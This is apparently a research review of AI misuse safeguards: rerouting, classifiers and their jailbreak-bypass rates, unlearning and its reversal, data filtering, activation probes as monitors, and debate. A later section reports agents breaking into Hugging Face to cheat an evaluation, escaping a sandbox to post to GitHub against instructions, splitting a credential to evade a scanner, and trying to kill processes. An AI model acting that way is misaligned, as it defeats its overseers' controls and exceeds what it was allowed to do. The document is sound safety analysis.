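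Rerouting also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. On 500 ordinary requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Zou and colleagues pointed out that Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests. The increase was modest by comparison, but a company would still have to weigh it against protection that turned out to be partial.

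### Whether any leading developer uses it

No leading developer appears to have said that it uses representation rerouting in a model it offers to users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, surveyed its members' safeguards in the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The survey covers refusal training, data filtering, classifiers and several less common methods, but not rerouting. It lists the closest method, changing a model based on an understanding of its internals, as a direction for future research. Such a survey could easily miss a method that one company uses without announcing it.

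The nearest documented relative is the short-lived safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that could use steering vectors.

Gray Swan, the start-up where several of the inventors worked, turned the research into Cygnet, which it offered to developers as a model they could run on their own machines and as a tool for moderating text. At 8 billion parameters, Cygnet was too small to count as frontier deployment. In *Find AI Failures Before They Find You*, the company now promotes Cygnal, which monitors AI systems while they run. Cygnal is a safeguard placed around the model, like those the leading developers use.

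### The classifiers that developers deployed

An input classifier checks a user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the model's response. Either can block the exchange without any change to the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one of each. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content in a "constitution", which is separate from the document that describes Claude's values. A language model then generated requests and responses of each kind, which the team translated and paraphrased to make varied training data. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the whole response will be harmful, so it can stop a response partway through.

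Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

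An improved version had much lower overhead. In automated tests about chemical weapons, the model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed weaknesses in these classifiers too, and describes three successive replacements. The table counts serious bypasses, meaning those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

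| Design | Serious bypasses | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for whatever it flags | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe that reads the model's hidden states, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

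Each design's cost figure is relative to the cost of the older classifiers, not the cost of running the model they protect. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the newest design would add roughly 1%. Most of the saving comes from sending only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the rates suggest. The three newer designs had a total of 8 serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older design, but the counts are too small to rank the three. The questions and rewards offered to attackers also changed over time. Specialists outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

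The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the newest system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Fable 5 triggers its classifiers much more often. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* gives Anthropic's launch figure as fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the launch figure includes correct blocks and a session can contain many requests. Fable's classifiers also cover more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block more borderline requests than before, accepting more false alarms. For blocked biology requests, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Claude Opus 5 as the fallback, replacing Opus 4.8.

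Other leading developers use similar arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's system, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation involves a dangerous subject and, if so, passes it to a second classifier that uses more compute. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions input filters against abuse.

### Robustness, cost or ease of updating

Nobody has published a comparison of rerouting and classifiers on the same frontier model against the same attacks, so we can't explain developers' choice of classifiers by robustness alone. Both methods did well in their inventors' tests, and both turned out to have weaknesses. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues considered it unclear whether methods based on a model's internals could match classifiers against universal jailbreaks. That doubt gave Anthropic a reason to prefer classifiers, but it didn't show that rerouting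 was worse.

Rerouting does, however, have an advantage in compute. It takes a short training run and adds no compute to each answer, whereas the classifiers of early 2025 added almost a quarter. Zou and colleagues had criticised input and output filters as "cumbersome, resource-intensive" and still open to attack, and they were right about the computing resources at the time. The extra compute that classifiers needed fell sharply only after Anthropic had committed to using them.

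A better argument for classifiers is that they added fewer false refusals. Rerouting raised refusals of harmless requests by 4 percentage points on Llama 3, while classifiers raised them by 0.38 points. In a million harmless requests, those increases would mean 40,000 and 3,800 more refusals. But the figures come from different requests and models, and rerouting covered many kinds of harm while these classifiers covered only chemical weapons. A fair comparison would probably show a smaller gap.

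Classifiers are easy to update, and this explanation fits the record best. It is also one that Sharma and colleagues gave. They considered classifiers more flexible and easier to deploy because using them requires no change to how a developer fine-tunes its main model. To cover a new danger, the developer adds it to the list of forbidden content and generates new training data. To make the system stricter or more lenient, it changes a threshold. When someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, Anthropic trained a better classifier to block it, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*.

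To repair rerouting, a developer would have to retrain part of the main model and then check that it could still write code, answer medical questions and do everything else customers pay for. Classifiers also let Anthropic sell the same weights under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different protections. A developer could try something similar by storing the rerouting changes separately and loading them only for some users, but it would then have to test two models.

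This explanation works for companies that run their models on their own servers, but not for developers that publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. Rerouting is part of the weights, so it should appeal to those developers, yet none of the leading ones appears to have adopted it. The test results are a better explanation for their choice. People often download open models to train them further, and O'Brien and colleagues found that even harmless further training wears rerouting away.

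## Unlearning hazardous knowledge, and the view that its aim was met by other means

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, so that someone who gets past every other safeguard still learns nothing useful. Classifiers, refusal training and representation rerouting all leave that knowledge in the weights.

A model that refuses to answer and a model that doesn't know the answer can look the same in conversation. Researchers can tell them apart in two ways. They can give the model a multiple-choice test and check which option it assigns the highest probability, so that a refusal can't hide the knowledge. They can also train the model a little further and measure how fast its score rises, because a model recovers suppressed knowledge much faster than it learns a subject from scratch.

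### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version in the conference paper has 3,668.

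Publishing a test that contained real weapons knowledge would help the people the test was meant to stop. The specialists who wrote the questions therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, resembles it or forms part of it. They removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Models scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable stand-in for the private ones.

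A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, but a high score is less informative, because a model may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into a workable plan.

### How RMU works

The removal method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), is the one that representation rerouting grew out of. Like rerouting, it compares the model in training with a frozen original. Training reduces

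L = E_h[ (1/n) Σ_t ‖M(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_o[ (1/m) Σ_t ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² ]

Here M(t) is the new model's hidden state for token t at one chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's. The first sum runs over the n tokens of a hazardous text and the second over the m tokens of an ordinary text. E_h and E_o are averages over all the hazardous texts and all the ordinary texts. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets the target size of the hidden states on hazardous text, and α sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the hidden states on ordinary text.

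Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, u was (0.8, 0.6) and c was 10. The target for every hazardous token would then be (8, 6). A hazardous token with the state (1, 2) would add 7² + 4² = 65 to the loss, and training would push it towards the target. If an ordinary token's state shifted by just 0.1, the squared distance would be 0.01, but multiplying it by α, which was 1,200 for the smallest model, would add 12 to the loss. The easiest way to reduce the loss is therefore to change the hazardous states and leave the ordinary ones almost unchanged.

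The hazardous texts were biology papers and cybersecurity documents, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. An earlier version of the method pushed hidden states in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction did just as well. The method worked because it made the hidden states much larger, which left later layers unable to process them.

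They tested RMU on three open models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning, and a conversation score out of 10. The general test is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General test | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
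| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | – |

Scores on hazardous questions fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, and general ability barely changed. Of three older unlearning methods tried on Zephyr, the one that removed the most biology knowledge still left a biology score of 43.8%, and it cut the conversation score to 1.43. The knowledge also seemed hard to recover through prompting. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. That test used only one question from each subject.

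The 25% baseline is misleading, though, because O'Brien and colleagues later found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. All three unlearned models scored lower than that, so RMU probably did more than delete facts. It seems to have left the models unable to make sense of questions on these subjects, as one would expect from a method that scrambles hidden states.

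### Why the knowledge comes back

The first paper on RMU reported its main weakness. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity documents, its score recovered. Later research found that training on unrelated subjects can also restore removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment by Deeb and Roger in which a model that had unlearned business questions recovered the answers after training on subjects such as chemistry. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that many unlearning methods mostly suppress a model's outputs and leave the underlying knowledge in place.

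An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps explain this. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. This is the best result an unlearning method that works on outputs could achieve. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

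All three then trained on Korean text. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only one. Two models can therefore behave identically while one retains most of what it needs to produce Korean.

Relearning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU doesn't prevent it and designed the method for hosted models, which people can use only through a company's service. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, but the company can apply unlearning again after the customer's training, before anyone uses the model. Relearning is therefore not a decisive objection to unlearning in hosted models, but companies can also protect those models with classifiers. Unlearning fails for open-weight models, whose developers have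 few other options.

### The dual-use objection

Much of the biology that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous also helps people make vaccines. After RMU, Zephyr kept its score in college biology but did much worse in computer security and introductory virology. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

They also used RMU to remove three harmless subjects from Zephyr and measured the effect on a related subject that they wanted to keep.

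| Subject removed | Score on it | Related subject | Score on that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |

RMU worked better when the ordinary text was very different from the hazardous text, because training on similar text tended to restore the removed knowledge. This makes it difficult to preserve a related subject by including it in the ordinary text. The problem would be most severe for a developer who wants to remove dangerous virology and keep the rest.

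Li and colleagues replied that some knowledge in biology, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack, and that a model can lose it with little harm to medicine. For knowledge that defenders need, they proposed giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved researchers the original. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos also give two levels of access, but through different classifiers.

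### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep hazardous text out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. Li and colleagues mentioned this option in 2024 but objected that users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. In later experiments, filtering resisted fine-tuning far better than unlearning did.

Hazardous documents are hard to find among hundreds of millions of others. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers, then flagged every document in their training data that contained at least two of them. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, used in the last stage of training, a small classifier reviewed only the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless, which cut the share removed from that stage from 9.36%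 to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no loss in other subjects. Restoring the hazardous knowledge took up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology on top of the filtering, but this didn't help and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

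Dropping whole documents is crude because a document can mix dangerous and harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They point to the early language model GPT-2, which learned some French from short quotations in English documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

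At the largest size, the model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse in other subjects, including biology. Undoing the filter by further training was ten times as hard as undoing a leading unlearning method.

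Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that filtering could backfire because a model might need to know about a danger to recognise and refuse requests related to it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

### What filtering can't do

In experiments so far, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford's study found this, as did two others, one of which went up to 5 billion parameters. A likely reason is that large models learn more specialised facts, which they can get only from specialised text, while small models learn mostly general patterns of language found in any text. The trend may not continue in frontier models, which are much larger still and also reason at length. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) raises the concern that larger models could fill the gaps by reasoning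 from what they still know, for example by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Such models could help design dangerous viruses, and developers usually release their weights. As ordinary models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins got only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins. The protection was uneven, with most of it coming from a single family of viruses.

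Training the largest filtered model on the removed proteins restored its performance at a computing cost of $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. Ten thousand steps of training is far more than the few hundred that defeat other methods, but it is still cheap on a model the size of theirs. Both attacks require a collection of the hazardous material, which an attack on an unlearned model may not.

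### Which developers filter

Rathi and Radford report that most frontier developers do some basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) add Anthropic in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Among biological models, Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and ESM3-open without a large set of viral proteins.

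O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the general-purpose developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content gave precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they checked the result. "Harmful content" can also mean abusive language or sexual material, so a company's statement that it filters its data doesn't establish that its model lacks dangerous biological knowledge.

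### Storing knowledge where developers can remove it

Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used as a filter was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Their method, which tolerates such errors better, reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. Text labelled as hazardous changes only that part, text labelled as safe changes only the rest, and unlabelled text can change both. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

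The method works even when many labels are missing. The reserved part soon becomes the one that responds to the hazardous subject, so unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much biology text each version needed to regain an ordinary model's performance.

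| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 92 million |
| Reserved parameters | 92 million |

The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same level in other subjects.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) gave each restricted subject its own removable module. A developer could then train one model and switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory or cybersecurity for a security firm. With four restricted subjects, one training run gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering.

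With labels for only half the data, the modules removed more knowledge than filtering did, but both methods left a good deal behind. A model with a subject switched off performed on that subject like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues also warn that using the modules in production would take significant effort, that frontier developers may not want the added complexity, and that nobody knows whether the separation would survive post-training.

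Both methods must be in place from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a version for existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Further training on hazardous text changes only a few designated experts, while training on general text runs with those experts switched off, so the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays. The developer can then remove the designated experts.

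### Training a student after unlearning

The Korean experiment suggests another solution. If a model that starts from random weights can copy another model's behaviour without picking up its hidden knowledge, a developer can apply ordinary unlearning first and then train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the result. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

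Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, then repairing it by training it to imitate the undamaged version. More damage makes the removed knowledge harder to recover but takes more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

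Those results came from small models made to forget Korean or multiplication. On a 2-billion-parameter Google model tested with the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general test score by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A large developer could use more text for the repair.

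### Whether developers adopted the aim

Leading developers have adopted the aim of keeping hazardous information from users, and they pursue it with refusal training and classifiers. For hosted models, these methods provide most of the benefit of unlearning.

The evidence that developers have adopted the original aim, a model that lacks the knowledge, is much weaker. They report some filtering, but outsiders can't tell how much hazardous science it removes. Anthropic's arrangement suggests a lot remains. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so the model behind Fable also contains whatever Mythos can explain to a vetted biologist. Anthropic may have filtered out a narrow core of weapons knowledge, but for the wider area its classifiers cover, it restricts access to knowledge the model has.

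Filtering is also a different technique from unlearning. It is older than RMU, and it has no step that removes something a model has already learned. The methods with removable parameters are closer to unlearning, but they have no documented frontier deployment either.

The availability of substitutes explains well why unlearning stalled for hosted models, where a company could have dealt with relearning by applying unlearning last. For open-weight models, the better explanation is that unlearning is easily undone. The Frontier Model Forum gives both reasons in a June 2025 report. It lists targeted unlearning under "Exploratory Methods", warns that modest effort may reverse it, and notes that developers rely more on safeguards applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

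That report is also the best evidence that the leading companies weren't using unlearning, and it is now a year and a half old. A system card stating that a developer had applied unlearning to a model on sale would overturn this conclusion, as would a statement that it had unlearned hazardous material from a large model before distilling a smaller one, which is probably the easiest way for the technique to enter production. Outsiders could test open-weight models themselves. If a model failed questions on hazardous biology, did well in neighbouring subjects and then recovered the missing knowledge after a few hundred steps of training on unrelated text, it would almost certainly have been through unlearning or something close to it, because a model trained on filtered data would have had nothing to recover.

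## Techniques revived after years of disuse, and the view that others may follow

A technique may stall because it was proposed too early, even if the idea is sound. Developers may return to it once models are more capable, computing is cheaper, or companies take the danger it addresses seriously. They returned to step checking, for example, when they wanted models that could write proofs.

The view that other disused techniques may be revived is hard to refute, because a technique's supporters can always reply that its time hasn't come. The view becomes testable if they name the missing condition, since others can then check whether the technique is adopted once that condition is met. Of the techniques that have drawn new interest, linear probes fit the view best, ahead of side-effect avoidance and debate between AI systems.

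### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. To train a probe for harmful requests, researchers collect hidden states from texts they have labelled harmful or harmless, then adjust w and b, without changing the model, until p matches the labels.

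Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −3.

| Hidden state | Score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 | 88% |
| (1, 2) | 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 | 5% |

The probe divides the space of hidden states with a linear boundary and classifies everything on one side as harmful. It works only if the model's harmful and harmless states are already mostly separate.

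Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes to study image classifiers. They attached probes at successive depths of ResNet-50 and trained each one to name the object in a picture. The error rate fell from 94% at the first probe after the input to 31% at the last, so the network was gradually making the categories easier to separate. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers and made sure that measuring never affected the model, but they didn't propose probes as a safeguard.

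### From research tool to monitor

Probes became attractive as safeguards when companies needed to check every conversation for misuse. A separate classifier has to process the whole text again, while a probe reuses numbers the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. They also found that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers do, so combining a probe with a classifier catches more attacks.

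Anthropic's December 2025 trial on real traffic was a shadow deployment, in which a new system usually scores traffic without acting on it. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google had deployed probes to detect misuse in versions of Gemini offered to users. Their report came more than nine years after Alain and Bengio's paper.

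The original design needed changes first. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens that contained a request for help with a cyberattack among pages of ordinary code. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was used as a separate classifier to read the prompts. The last column covers attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

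| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Newer probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The first probe failed because it averaged scores over the whole prompt, so a few high-scoring tokens had little effect. If 10 consecutive tokens of a 1,000-token prompt score 2 and the rest score −3, the average is −2.95, which the probe converts to a 5% probability of harm. Taking the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens instead gives a score of 2 and a probability of 88%. But this method can raise false alarms on long prompts, because any of their many harmless stretches might score high.

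The newer probe reduces these false alarms by passing the hidden states through a small neural network and learning which tokens to focus on, so it is no longer strictly linear. It cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the other 8% or so of prompts gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

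Later probes moved further from the original. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one from Reflection AI that keeps a running memory of the conversation. They set it and a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3 to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it had trained on about a million labelled passages and Kimi K3 had no special training for the task. On single requests outside a long session, the two caught similar shares of harmful requests, but the probe flagged 5.7% of harmless ones and Kimi K3 flagged 2.9%.

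The probe also reduced the success rate of recorded attacks on Reflection's model from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

Running probes in a live service takes engineering as well as research. With 64 people using the model at once, Reflection's probe reduced output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that lets a probe stop a response before the next token. By default, the software drops data from a slow probe so that users don't have to wait.

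### Anthropic's priorities and its warning

Companies wanted probes as misuse monitors because of cost, and also because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's text may reveal less and less. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

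Anthropic's newer tools provide more than a yes-or-no score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. A probe would have detected this only if someone had thought to train one for it.

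The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

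Probes could also become less useful if developers trained models against them, because a model might learn to hide the signal, as OpenAI's model learned to stop writing about its cheating. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores in training but leave open whether a model could learn to evade the probe.

### Side effects in language-model agents

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused trouble on real computers of the kind that impact measures were meant to prevent. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness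 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as in the example of the robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest account of a developer's response. During internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods was told to post its results only to Slack. Its benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them later to keep the scanner from detecting it.

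OpenAI paused access and built tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which kept the model's behaviour acceptable for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated all the misses low severity but published no failure rates. In one miss, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. The severity rating would have been higher if it were based on the attempt rather than the outcome. The model was available only inside OpenAI, so these safeguards alone don't count as frontier deployment.

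Researchers working on impact measures had already met some of these difficulties. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other contestants had seen the method and used it in their own entries, so withdrawing it didn't undo its effect. The harm in the split credential case can't be seen in any single step, and both impact-measure groups simulated several steps ahead to catch harm of this kind.

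OpenAI's solution works differently, though. Its monitor looks for signs that the model is crossing a limit set by the user or the developer, whereas an impact penalty compares the world with a baseline and ignores permission. The two can disagree:

| Action | Permission monitor | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an archive because the user asked | Allows it | Penalises it |
| Leaving the sandbox but changing nothing outside | Flags it | Attainable utility preservation penalises the gain in power; relative reachability may not |
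| Posting a harmless result where the user said not to | Flags it | May barely register it |

A permission monitor suits a company with paying customers, since customers often want large changes. Its weakness is that someone has to state the limits or the monitor has to infer them, which is the problem impact measures were meant to fix.

OpenAI's account cites no research on impact measures, and no leading developer appears to have credited that research for its agent training. The closest link is Overman and Bayati's academic work. The change for developers was that their agents became more capable and then failed in ways the developers had to explain in public.

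### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it, and the proposal depends on this.

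Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one. Each system states a subtotal for each half. Because the totals differ, the subtotals must differ for at least one half, and the debate moves to that half. After ten rounds the systems disagree about a single invoice, which the judge reads, so a debater who reports the true figures always wins.

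Irving and colleagues explained this using complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP, such as whether a proposed sudoku solution is right. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes problems such as working out who wins certain board games under perfect play.

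In 2018, no language model could argue well enough for a realistic test of debate, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns choosing them.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a serious difficulty they called the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater in the invoice example can always work out the true subtotals, but in other debates a dishonest debater might offer a 1,000-step argument with one faulty step that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, but if it has to pick a step for the judge at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the faulty one.

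Early tests with people were also disappointing. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in 2022 that reading one short argument for each side didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Results improved when debates ran for several rounds. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human debaters argue about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

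By 2024, language models were able to take over as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of a weaker model as judge from 48% to 76%. The judges again could not read the text, but the debaters could show them verified quotations from it.

That advantage may not carry over to frontier models, where the judge can often see everything but can't follow it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate both when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't and when the judge could see everything. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped in the first case and gave mixed results in the second.

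Theoretical work has resumed too. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new form of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One system breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Their guarantee requires an assumption about how stable those estimates are. Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also sketched how a company might argue that a system trained by debate is safe.

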